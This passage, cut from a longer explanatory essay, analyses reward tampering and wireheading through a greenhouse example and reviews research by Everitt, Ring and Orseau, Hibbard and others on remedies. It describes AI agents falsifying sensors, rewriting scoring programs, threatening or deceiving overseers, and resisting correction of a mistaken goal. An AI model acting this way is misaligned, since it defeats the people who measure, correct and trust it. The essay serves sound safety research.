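|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its reward counter | Yes | Reward-function tampering | Reward signal |
| Threatens the people who set its reward | Yes | Tampering with feedback | None |
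| Seizes the barometers and sets them high | Yes | Input tampering | Observation function |
| Builds a small dome around each barometer | Yes | Input tampering | Observation signal |
| Builds one dome around the planet | No | Neither, if people wanted only higher pressure | None |
| Fills the atmosphere with CO₂ | No | Gaming | None |

The small domes are harder to classify than they look, because each barometer correctly reports the air that touches it. Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a picture is held in front of a camera. The camera still shows what is in front of it, but its image no longer reveals what matters for the task. The domes likewise break the link between the barometers and the atmosphere. Majha and colleagues' scheme classifies the domes the same way only if the air inside them counts as part of the observation rather than the outside world. They say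 this boundary is difficult to choose, and loosely treat anything that directly affects the agent's sensors as part of the observation.

There is real disagreement about how to classify the threat. Armstrong has no doubt that it is wireheading. Everitt's comment lists the user's preferences among the targets of tampering, but a threat may leave those preferences unchanged. Frightened judges can want what they wanted before, know exactly what the air pressure is, and still give the verdict that the AI demands.

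The later paper by Everitt and colleagues has a better category for this, *feedback tampering*, which is improper influence on how people train or update the reward function. The paper counts it as a form of reward-function tampering and reserves "wireheading" for interference with the scoring program or its output. By these definitions, threatening judges to corrupt their feedback is feedback tampering but not wireheading.

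In Majha and colleagues' set-up, the person who writes the reward function plays no further part, so the AI has no judge to threaten. Even if a judge were added to the outside world, threatening the judge would not count as wireheading, because on their definition an agent that changes only the outside world does not wirehead. The threat would have to be specification gaming, like the boat circling in a lagoon, since they conjecture that this is the only other kind of misalignment. This follows from leaving people out of the model, so it doesn't show that threats leave the measurement intact.

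If people are part of the measurement channel, as the grower is, Armstrong's verdict is the natural one.

### Five routes in the greenhouse

Given the dispute over threats, it seems better to check what has happened to each link in the chain before naming the route. In the table below, the grower wanted the air at 22 °C when setting the task. The first four routes leave it at 15 °C, and the last warms it.

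| What the AI does | Which variable changed? | Whose beliefs are now false? | Would an independent thermometer expose it? | Is the intended result achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a heat source beside the thermometer | The reading in the log | The grower's, about the air | Yes | No |
| Edits the scoring program | The scoring rule | The grower's, about what the score means | No | No |
| Sends the grower a false report | The grower's picture of the air | The grower's, about the air | Yes, if the grower reads it | No |
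| Persuades the grower to accept 15 °C | The grower's standards | Perhaps nobody's | No | No, by the original standard |
| Lies to the fuel supplier to get an early delivery | The delivery date | The supplier's | No | Yes |

An independent thermometer would not reveal the edit to the program, because its reading matches the log. Both show 15 °C, but the program still awards full marks. The grower could expose the edit by recomputing the score from the log with a clean copy of the program.

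A grower deceived by a false report is like a thermometer with a lamp beside it. The grower's verdict and the thermometer's reading no longer depend on the air, and accurate information corrects both. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it seemed to the evaluator to be holding the object. The evaluator still wanted a real grasp, so a view from the side would probably have been enough to correct the verdict. The comparison with a sensor is imperfect because a grower, unlike a thermometer, may become suspicious and go to look at the plants.

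If the AI has changed the grower's standards, more accurate measurement cannot change the verdict, because the grower is not missing any facts. The grower may have read both thermometers, know that the air is at 15 °C and still approve the work. Whether the observed reward still matches the intended reward then depends on which standards define the intended reward. The AI has failed by the standards the grower held when setting the task, and it has succeeded by the grower's current standards only because it changed them.

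The table also does not distinguish a bad change of mind from a good one. Its entries would be the same whether the AI had correctly pointed out that this crop grows better at 15 °C or had worn the grower down with weeks of complaints about the boiler. The difference is whether the influence worked through the grower's informed judgement, which a thermometer cannot measure.

Krakovna and colleagues give a similar example of an AI that manages traffic. It can satisfy its users by giving useful directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both earn a high reward, and the researchers see no clear distinction between the two for such a system. They class the nudging as reward tampering because they regard the users' preferences as a physical record of the objective, stored in people's heads.

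*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) distinguishes such cases from reward tampering. The paper uses the term *user tampering* for a recommender system changing people's opinions so that later recommendations succeed more often. In its example, two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics because of an interest the system does not observe. If the system gradually made Bob interested in politics too, his later clicks would be genuine, and an audit of the click counter would find nothing wrong.

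An agent that learns its objective from people as it works can also influence their standards. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* explains that a person's feedback can correct a bad reward function, but that an agent can also optimise this feedback by manipulating the person, and so manipulate which reward function it learns.

A threatened grower fits neither pattern. The grower's beliefs are true, the grower's standards have not changed, and a second thermometer would only confirm what the grower already knows. The thermometer could still help someone the AI has not threatened, such as a business partner, who can compare the temperature with the grower's approval.

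In the fuel supplier case, the AI invents an emergency, the fuel arrives early, the boiler runs, and the log correctly shows 22 °C. The AI earned its reward by producing the intended result, so this isn't reward hacking. But it deceived the supplier, and another customer may have gone without fuel. Comparing the signal with the result can't reveal this kind of wrong, however good the sensors are.

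The AI can also tamper with a measurement by influencing someone outside the measurement channel. If it persuades an electrician who has no say in the score to hang the thermometer above a hot pipe, the log will be wrong, just as if the AI had moved the thermometer itself.

### A fuzzy category and its remedies

One objection is that "wireheading" is not a useful category, even if all these distinctions hold. On this view, it is a fuzzy part of specification gaming whose cases share no feature that a solution could target, so a method that solved all wireheading but left the rest of specification gaming unsolved would be surprising. Wireheading is also unlikely to be the only kind of gaming that could lead to a catastrophe. A commenter on Armstrong's post adds that the remedies are the same: a reward function that matches the real goal, or enough separate reward functions, each with diminishing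 returns, that abusing any one gains little.

The greenhouse is a counterexample to the commenter's first remedy. A scoring rule could rate every temperature exactly as the grower would and still award full marks when a lamp stands beside the thermometer, because its input is 22. Using several scoring rules would not help if they all read the same log. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* distinguishes gaming, which calls for a more accurate reward function, from tampering, which may call for stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the feedback. Africa and Ting go further and call the solutions fundamentally different. They want better-specified rewards to prevent ordinary reward hacking, but they want to prevent wireheading by building systems that do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them.

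Different kinds of tampering also need different remedies. Everitt and colleagues found at least one design principle against each of the two kinds they studied, reward-function tampering and input tampering. One principle is to make the reward depend on the whole history of the agent's actions and observations. Such a reward function could withhold reward from an agent that had falsified its sensor, but it could not penalize an agent for replacing the reward function, because the replacement would then determine the reward.

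This answers the claim that no kind of wireheading has its own remedy, but it does not justify the broad category. The remedies apply to narrower kinds of tampering with clear boundaries, not to everything people call wireheading. Kasirzadeh and Evans, for example, found existing strategies against reward tampering insufficient against user tampering. Some remedies also apply beyond tampering. Researchers had proposed, as a remedy for tampering, that an agent should judge a possible change by its current objective. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) develops this idea and applies it to other kinds of reward hacking as well.

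Everitt and colleagues state that their principles do not settle how to specify a good reward. A weather AI with no reason to tamper with its counter or barometers, or to manipulate its supervisors, could still fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide if its reward were badly specified.

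## Changing how the reward is computed

A grower who has specified the reward badly will want to correct it later, so someone has to be able to edit the greenhouse's scoring program. The AI might then edit it too, and give itself the maximum score even when the greenhouse is cold. The grower could lock or encrypt the file, but Everitt and colleagues do not expect such defences to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. They look instead for an agent that has no reason to tamper with the file.

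### A reward function inside the world

In their model, the agent's reward at time t is R(S_t; Θ_t), the score that the function then in force gives to the state of the world. The function's parameters, Θ_t, can change from one step to the next, with probabilities

P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t, Θ*, S_t, A_t)

The formula includes the intended function Θ* because the user's corrections depend on it, and the action A_t because the agent can interfere. It therefore covers both a grower who fixes a mistake in the program and an AI that rewrites the program.

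To tell the two apart, Everitt and colleagues add conditions under which the user expects the reward function in use to match the intended one, at least eventually. Typically, the agent must not interfere with the source code or the feedback that trains the function. An agent tampers if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions. No one can identify tampering from the probabilities alone, because someone must first decide which part of the world counts as the reward function and how it ought to change.

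### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the model with a gridworld, a small board of squares on which an agent can push one diamond and two rocks into a goal area. At each step it receives

R_t = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area)

Each parameter has its own square and flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on it. Another square represents the user, and visiting it sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The conditions are that the agent neither walks around the user nor visits the parameter squares.

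If the goal area has room for all three objects, the reward for each time step works out as follows.

| In the goal area | Initial function (rocks +1, diamonds −1) | Intended function (rocks −1, diamonds +1) | Tampered function (both +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rocks | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| The diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | −1 | 3 |

A standard RL agent maximises the rewards it will actually receive, so it aims for the 3. It visits the diamond parameter's square once, which leaves both parameters at +1, and then collects everything. It also avoids the user, whose correction would turn the 3 into −1. The detour to the square takes a few steps, so in a very short game the agent might earn more by going straight for the rocks. By the user's standard, the result is worse than the score of 0 for an empty goal area.

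An agent has no reason to tamper with a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state. But a greenhouse program that received the maximum reward at any temperature would also have no reason to regulate the temperature, so it would be useless.

### Scoring the future by the present rule

The remedy changes one subscript. At time k, a standard agent picks the plan with the highest expected value of

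Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

where the sum runs over all future steps t. The modified agent maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for an agent that can rewrite any of its own code. An agent using current-RF optimization simulates the states each plan would lead to, then scores them with its current reward function. *Stable Pointers to Value II* draws the same contrast between assessing a plan with the current utility function and predicting what that function will output later.

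When the greenhouse AI considers a plan to edit the reward program, it simulates a season at 15 °C. The edited program would give that season the maximum score, but the AI scores it with the present program, which gives it zero. The AI would score higher if the present program were more lenient, but no action can change the program that was in force before the action.

The current-RF agent must be able to run the reward function on imagined states, whereas a standard agent only needs to receive a number after acting. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) notes that this is easiest when the agent knows the function's parameters. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the idea in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, using a board where the agent could change the reward by pushing a word around. The board had more rocks than diamonds, and the initial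 function correctly rewarded diamonds. A standard agent soon learned to push the word and collect rocks. The current-RF agent left the word alone and received less reward, but it was much better at collecting diamonds.

### Two ways to plan for a change of goal

An agent that always uses its present reward function gets a new objective whenever that function changes. It might push rocks into the goal area, then push them out again after the user corrects the function. This behaviour is *time-inconsistent*, a term that *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses for an agent that changes its plan over time. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of current-RF agent by whether they take this inconsistency into account when planning.

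A *TI-considering* agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) expects each later action to serve whichever reward function is in force by then, but it scores the results with its present function. At the start of the game, its present function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, it will later gather the diamond, which the initial function scores at −1 a step. If it flips the diamond parameter, it will later gather all three objects, which score 1. If it does neither, it will gather two rocks, which score 2. So it avoids the parameter squares, walks around the user and gathers rocks. This is still tampering because the agent has broken the condition about the user, even though it has not rewritten anything.

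A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions, even though this may be false. In such a plan, meeting the user makes no difference, so the agent has no reason to take a detour around them. It sets off to gather rocks by the direct route, which passes through the user's square. There the user corrects its reward function, and it gathers diamonds instead.

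This is the right result, but it depends on the layout of the board. The agent is indifferent to correction, so it would have gathered rocks if the user had been in a far corner. It is just as indifferent to damage, and would step on a parameter square in its path. The current-RF agent in the word-pushing experiment had a similar weakness, since it could switch from diamonds to rocks if it pushed the word by accident.

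Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. If power surges sometimes corrupt the greenhouse program, a TI-considering AI has a reason to fit a surge protector, and a TI-ignoring one does not. But the TI-considering AI also has a reason to keep the grower away from the file, because a correction would change its later actions just as a surge might.

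Designers may get either variant without choosing it. Q-learning and SARSA, two standard learning methods, value actions differently. Q-learning assumes that the best available action will follow, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally be TI-ignoring and that some versions of SARSA may be TI-considering.

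### What a forward-looking agent protects

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) had earlier studied the same choice in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, using an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent enter a command that replaces its utility function, which scores outcomes, with one that always returns 1. If the agent judges each future moment by the function it will have at that moment, entering the command is optimal, since 1 is the highest possible score. If it judges the future by its present function and foresees how it would play after the change, it does not enter the command, because it would then score 1 for any move and have no reason to play well.

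*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent of the second kind will not modify its utility function, assuming it modifies itself only for a strict gain. The 2016 proof drops that assumption. Even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily, its modifications leave its later actions optimal by the original function. The designer therefore doesn't have to penalise self-modification, and the agent remains free to make its code faster. The agent could still alter the chess program to report false wins, a separate problem that *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) addresses.

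Such an agent therefore protects its later choices, and it can tolerate a change to its reward function that doesn't affect them. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) shows this with a simulated agent that builds petrol cars and could change its reward for electric ones. If the new reward for electric cars is below 2, the agent goes on building petrol cars, so the change makes no difference. If the new reward is exactly 2, the agent might build either kind, which is a loss under the original function, so it does not make the change. The agent also has a reason to block any physical process that would corrupt its reward function.

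### Three assumptions

Everitt and colleagues show that if the reward function is private, state-based and uninformative about the world, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent can have for the function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the function if it is private and state-based, even if it is informative about the world.

A function is *private* if it can affect the rest of the world only through what the agent does. A function that other people can read is not private. Suppose the greenhouse's fuel supplier inspects its customers' software and gives priority to those whose scoring rules penalise cancelled orders. The AI could then get more fuel, and a warmer greenhouse, by adding such a penalty to its own program. It would have a reason to do this even though it judges the result by the old program. Everitt and colleagues mention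 the general case, in which an agent changes its function to convince others that it will cooperate.

*State-based* means that the reward for a given moment depends on the state of the world at that moment, not on the reward function in use at the time. A grower could easily break this assumption by adding a bonus for every week in which the program gives full marks. The current function would then reward future scores as well as future temperatures, and the AI could earn the bonus by changing next week's program to give higher scores.

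The last assumption is that the function is *uninformative*, meaning that knowing it does not help the agent predict what will happen next. This assumption fails if the user's reaction to a change reveals something useful. For example, the AI might set the program to accept 15 °C just to see how soon the grower changes it back. A quick correction would show that someone is on site to receive a fuel delivery. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason to experiment, because it plans as if it will not see later versions of the function.

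Everitt and colleagues accept that in many settings these assumptions will not fully hold. The assumptions are still useful because a designer can check them one at a time, for instance by asking who else can read the program or whether any part of the score depends on earlier scores.

### Defending a mistake

Suppose the grower types 32 °C instead of 22 °C into the scoring program and would notice the mistake on day 10 of a 100-day season. A standard agent loses nothing when the grower corrects the mistake. It earns full marks for 32 °C before the correction and can earn full marks for 22 °C afterwards, which takes less gas. A TI-considering agent still scores the remaining 90 days by the mistaken rule, under which a greenhouse at 22 °C earns nothing. It therefore has a reason to prevent the correction, perhaps by leaving the temperature out of its weekly report. The remedy stops the AI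 from rewriting the program but gives it a new reason to deceive the grower.

This difficulty extends beyond reward functions stored in files. Everitt and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that their forward-looking agent will resist correction if its initial utility function is wrong. If its designers meant the function to change as the agent learned, the agent would have a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) argues that most value systems would lead an agent to prevent further updates to its values. Starting an agent with no values would not help, because it would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. One way to remove the resistance is to have the agent plan as if no correction will come. Another is to have it learn its reward from a user whom it has no reason to influence.

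*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* applies current-RF optimization to a learning system. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the system trains one copy of itself with that experience and another without it. It scores both policies with its current estimate of value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. The system evaluates its future behaviour by its current values, much as a TI-considering agent does.

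In the paper's version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The system kept to diamonds, while the ordinary learner it was built on exploited the switch. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the system performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, it took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as the ordinary learner.

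These tests were favourable to an agent that defends its goal. In the gridworld of Everitt and colleagues, the agent starts with a mistaken function and the user corrects it. Here, the system started with a good estimate, learned from data without reward hacking, and the switch would have corrupted it. The researchers varied this early training in only one gridworld, where the system did no better than the ordinary learner without it. Freezing the reward model after the early training, with no further checks, was enough to match the learner trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but failed where the model contained errors. The researchers warn that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences.

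Its formal guarantee has the same dependence. If the system's estimate of every policy's value is within ε of the true value, it never accepts a change that lowers true performance by more than 2ε or rejects one that raises it by more than 2ε. The factor of 2 arises because the system compares two estimates, each of which may be off by ε. An agent that starts with the mistaken function in the rocks-and-diamonds table values two rocks at 2 a step when their true value is −2, so ε is at least 4. The guarantee then allows errors of 8 a step, although the best and worst outcomes in the table differ by only 3 under the intended function.

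## Changing what the sensors report

An AI that judges every plan by its current scoring program still has a reason to warm the thermometer. The program gives full marks to any log that reads 22 °C, so a plan that puts a false 22 in the log earns full marks without changing the program. Current-RF optimization protects the rule that turns readings into a score, but not the readings themselves. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, likewise argue that the Gödel machine, the design behind current-RF optimization, would not stop an agent from falsifying its own inputs.

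### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau use the term *delusion box* for any mechanism that lets an agent modify its own observations. In their model, each action has two parts. One part acts on the world as usual. The other is a program, d, which the box runs on whatever the world sends back. If the world sends the observation e, the agent receives

o = d(e)

The delusion box's program, d, at first leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent can replace it at any step, and nothing in the outside world has access to it. A heat source beside the greenhouse thermometer acts as a delusion box, but a crude one, since it can only raise the reading.

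The paper compares four agents that resemble AIXI. Each agent considers every computable world that fits its observations, gives each world a prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The agents differ in what earns utility and how they weigh the future.

A *reward-seeking* agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to put a 1 there. It holds back only if it doubts that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it would earn without using it. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), because the reward can't exceed 1 even in worlds without a box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is 67% for an average reward of 0.5 and 87% for 0.85, the success rate of the greenhouse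 boiler.

A *goal-seeking* agent receives utility once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the amount. It has the box display the shortest series of observations that counts as success. Suppose success takes one step to fake and eleven to achieve. Faking it then yields 1,024 times as much utility, so the agent will try the box even if it thinks there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the box exists.

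A *prediction-seeking* agent earns utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It cannot always predict the real world, so it has the box send observations it can predict perfectly, such as an endless row of zeros.

A *knowledge-seeking* agent wants observations that rule out the most possible worlds. The output of its own program gives it no information about the world beyond the box, so it has no lasting use for the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment, and expect similar behavior from the version that has to learn about its environment. They present all four results as arguments, without complete proofs.

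Self-deception blinds some of these agents more than others. The reward-seeking agent overwrites only its reward and still receives the rest of its observation, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents replace the whole observation and can no longer see their real surroundings. This matters in the second half of the paper, where the environment can change the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent that already has full reward can only lose reward. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, its best strategy is to behave exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code intact. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. A prediction-seeking agent has to choose between watching for danger, which brings prediction errors, and staying blind.

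Majha and colleagues' blue tile is a small example of the reward-seeking case. Once an agent steps on it, every later action brings the same enormous reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. But such an agent would run a greenhouse badly, because it has no preference for 22 °C and might learn more by letting the boiler fail and recording what frost does to each crop. *Model-based Utility Functions* raises a similar objection, that the knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box only because it has a very specialised goal, and people will want agents with many other goals.

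### The reward before and after the sensor

Everitt and Hutter apply the idea to the reward alone. In their model, a principal (the person the agent works for) looks at the state of the world, s, and issues an *inner reward*, ř = u*(s), where u* is the principal's true utility function. The agent never receives ř. It receives

r = d(ř)

where d is a *delusion function*. An intact sensor has d(ř) = ř. A sensor stuck at the maximum has d(ř) = 1, whatever ř may be. The function is part of the state of the world, so the agent's actions can change it.

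An RL agent picks the action with the highest expected reward r, so it benefits from a sensor stuck at a high reward. A *utility agent* picks the action with the highest expected u(s), which does not depend on r, so it gains nothing from making the sensor stick. Everitt and Hutter put an RL agent in a toy world of 20 states, each combining one of five outcomes with one of four delusion functions. These functions left the reward unchanged, reversed its sign, fixed it at −3 or fixed it at 3. The agent always chose a state with the reward fixed at 3.

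The difficulty with a utility agent is instead that someone has to write a utility function u that takes the agent's internal representation of the state as its input. In a neural network, the person writing u may be unable to interpret that representation.

### A lens full of diamonds

Everitt and colleagues model the whole observation, over many steps. At time t the agent and the reward function receive

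O_t = O(S_t; Θ_t)

S_t is still the state of the world, but Θ_t now describes the sensors instead of the reward function. In the greenhouse, it would include where the thermometer hangs and what stands next to it. Input tampering means pushing Θ_t outside its intended range. A robot that turns its head also changes what its camera shows, but this isn't tampering, because the designers expected it.

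Their example adapts the board with rocks and diamonds. The agent observes only four squares, up and to its right, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest observation of the goal area. Each visit to one square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and another square adds fake rocks. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to its camera lens, and trying to add a fifth clears them all. To earn the most reward, the agent covers its entire view with fake diamonds and walks to the goal area, without needing to move the real diamond.

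Sensors are harder to protect than programs because nobody can test them on arbitrary inputs. A scoring program takes a string of bits, so an agent can run today's version on any season it imagines. But a thermometer's input is a physical greenhouse, so the AI has to predict what the thermometer would show in the imagined season. If the plan puts a heat source beside it, the correct prediction is 22 °C.

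### When the agent needs the sensor too

In this gridworld, the agent and the reward function share their observations, so each fake diamond also hides a real square from the agent. The agent needs an accurate view to act well, just as the greenhouse AI needed its second thermometer, so it has some reason to leave the shared sensor alone.

Suppose the scoring program reads the greenhouse thermometer through a camera that is also the AI's only view of the door. Taping a photograph of a thermometer at 22 °C over the lens would secure the score, but the AI could no longer see the grower arrive. If the AI has a second camera of its own, it can cover the scoring camera and still watch the door. Everitt and colleagues note that separate observations remove this disincentive, and so strengthen the overall incentive to tamper.

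This is awkward for engineers, who would normally want the scoring sensor to be independent of the machine it scores. Independence helps if it puts the sensor beyond the AI's reach. But if the AI can still reach the sensor and now has another source of information, independence means the AI loses less by tampering.

If an agent uses the same sensor to act and to measure its success, it has a reason to keep the sensor accurate only while it needs the information to act. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that could make the car appear to be at its destination. The car needs accurate positions to drive, but once it appears to have arrived, it has no reason to drive.

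### Rewarding the whole record

One remedy is to make the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. In the greenhouse example, the scoring program might withhold the reward if the AI has bought a small heater and the temperature reading jumps while the boiler is off.

Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward function of this kind exists if a deterministic policy, which always responds to the same history in the same way, can reliably perform the task. The function rewards the agent only as long as the record matches that policy. On the board with fake diamonds, it rewards an agent that steps up once, steps right once and stops.

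They acknowledge that such a function has little practical use, because a designer who could write it could usually program the policy directly. A useful reward function would reward finished work and let the agent look for efficient ways to do it. The agent could then also look for ways of tampering that the function does not detect. The greenhouse AI might ask an electrician to move the thermometer "for better airflow", and nothing in the record would look wrong. The record must also contain some information about the task. If none of the observations depend on the air temperature, no function of them can recover it.

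### Rewarding what the agent believes

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he cannot see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He judges their happiness by that belief. Watching a film on television gives him false observations but does not change what he believes about them. An AI could work the same way if its reward depended on its model of the world instead of its latest observation.

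Hibbard's agent first learns a model, q, of its environment. It then computes the utility of a history h of actions and observations as

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

where z is a possible history of the model's hidden states and the sum runs over all of them. The agent weights the utility of each possibility by how likely its model makes that possibility.

Suppose the greenhouse AI earns 1 if the air is at 22 °C and 0 if it is not. The sum is then the probability that the AI assigns to the air being at 22 °C. If the AI leaves the boiler off and puts a heat source beside the thermometer, the log reads 22 °C. But h includes the AI's own actions, so under its model the heat source could explain the reading. If the AI thinks there is a 5% chance that the air is at 22 °C anyway, this plan has a value of 0.05, compared with 0.85 for heating the air.

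Hibbard analyzes an invented environment with three on-off variables. They follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them has a 1% chance of departing from it at each step. The agent observes two of the variables, can overwrite both observations, and earns utility when its action matches the third. Hibbard proves that an agent with the right model will not overwrite either observation, because it needs true observations to notice when the pattern has broken. He does not prove this for a broad class of agents. The argument also depends on the 1% chance, because in a perfectly predictable world an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observations and so has no such reason to keep its sensors working.

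In Hibbard's method, the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function can contain only a description, such as "the variable that neither observation shows". The agent then has to match the description to something in the model, and it may find no match or several. With a more realistic description, such as "John Smith is healthy", the agent must find both John Smith and his health among the structures it has learned. Hibbard assumes that an algorithm for this matching exists, which leaves a large step of his method open.

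Everitt and colleagues analyse a version in which the reward function directly receives the agent's *belief state*, its internal summary of what it has observed. One model might represent 90% confidence that the greenhouse is warm as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched from the first model to the second, a reward function written for the first would favour a cold greenhouse. Retraining can therefore change what the agent is rewarded for, even if the greenhouse stays the same. A TI-considering agent may have a reason to prevent the retraining, while a TI-ignoring agent has none, provided its model is private and its reward function is fixed.

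They conclude that belief-based rewards solve the problem only if the reward function can accurately infer from the belief state whether the task is complete. If it misreads some belief states, the agent can get reward by entering them without completing the task. The agent must also have the right beliefs. Training a model to predict future observations encourages it to track the real diamonds only if some later observation could reveal them. This is possible on the board, because the agent can clear its view. But if a greenhouse has only one thermometer, with a permanent heat source beside it, and the AI never observes any other effect of the cold, its model could predict every entry in the log without representing the air.

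### Comparing two predictions

Everitt and Hutter try to avoid hand-written functions of the agent's internal state by having the agent learn the principal's utility function from rewards. But learning alone does not prevent tampering, because the agent can manufacture the evidence it learns from.

They give the example of a chess agent that can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. The agent assigns a two-thirds probability to the principal valuing a loss at −1 and a one-third probability to the principal valuing it at 1. If it loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1, the reward appears to prove that the principal likes losses. The loss is then the best possible outcome according to the agent's updated beliefs.

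Their remedy allows an action only if two predictions give each reward the same probability. The first prediction uses the agent's model of the world, including the sensor, and the second uses its beliefs about what the principal values. If the agent loses with its sensor stuck at 1, the first prediction gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while the second gives it a probability of one third, so the rule forbids the action. Losing with a working sensor is allowed, but its expected value is −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

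The designer does not have to list the actions that count as tampering. But the two predictions have to agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to ensure this in general. In their toy world, they could calibrate the agent's beliefs using two states where they knew the sensor was accurate. Their theorem also covers only one action followed by one reward, so it does not address an agent that works all season and can learn from earlier rewards and plan to influence later ones.

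### Pointing at the apricot

Arbital's *Environmental goals* illustrates the problem with an example. A person wants an AI to put one apricot on a plate, and presses a reward button when they see it there. The AI could make a fake apricot, take control of the button, or alter the connection between the button and the AI's input. The person intended putting a real apricot on the plate to be the only practical way to get the reward, but a capable AI can find others.

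The proposed solution is to give the AI a goal about the cause of its sensor readings, such as an apricot in front of a camera. In statistical terms, the apricot is a *latent variable*, which the AI does not observe directly but can infer as an explanation for what it does observe. Hibbard proposes that the designer describe the variable in advance, while Arbital discusses how training might identify it.

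The page sets out a toy problem, which it describes as untested. At first, training restricts the AI's actions so tightly that it can earn a reward only by producing a real apricot. Training then allows a wider range of actions, which gives the AI easier ways to earn the reward. In a successful solution, the AI should keep producing apricots and use its new abilities to produce them more effectively. This requirement rules out simply switching off the AI's learning after the first stage. The AI must also have some way to interfere with every sensor, because otherwise it could succeed by treating a sensor it couldn't interfere with as its goal.

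One approach would use the statistics of causal models to identify the apricot while the AI is passive and cannot interfere with the signals. Another would train the AI not to tamper with them. As its range of actions grows, an extra signal would mark each fake way of earning the reward. After several rounds, the trainers would switch the extra signal off and check whether the AI still avoids new kinds of fakes.

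In a remark on the page, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the training approach easier to try but ad hoc, because the AI might learn only to avoid interfering with the reward itself. If a visitor left a lamp beside the greenhouse thermometer, an AI that had only learned not to put lamps there could accept the false reading, whereas an AI with a goal about the air temperature would turn up the boiler.

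### Reading what the model knows

Belief-based rewards and environmental goals both require someone to find what represents the air temperature inside the AI's learned model. A belief-based reward function has to read the temperature from the model to compute a score, and an environmental goal has to refer to it. Unlike a sensor's output, which engineers can label in advance, a trained network's internal variables come without labels.

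*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of extracting the information a model has when people's observations are incomplete. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) traces the problem to Christiano and colleagues in 2021 and explains it with two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* reports what the model represents internally, while a *human simulator* reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

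The grower might train a reporter to read the AI's internal state and answer the question "Is the air at 22 °C?" Training needs cases where the grower knows the answer, which would mostly be days when the thermometer works. On those days, a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers. When there is a hidden heat source, the direct translator answers no, but the human simulator answers yes because the grower would trust the log. Good performance in training therefore doesn't show which one the grower has built. The problem resembles Cohen's box and camera example, except that it concerns the reporter's answer instead of the reward.

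There is some evidence that a model's internal state can contain a correct answer when its output is wrong. Researchers have trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors in particular contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appears, and then read the models' internal activations with simple classifiers called *linear probes*. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), probes in the middle layers often found knowledge that was independent of the final output. *Split Personality Training* (2026) likewise describes probes that recovered correct answers when the output was wrong. The researchers had planted the errors and knew the right answers, an advantage that a grower with one compromised thermometer would not have.

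### A test for tampered measurements

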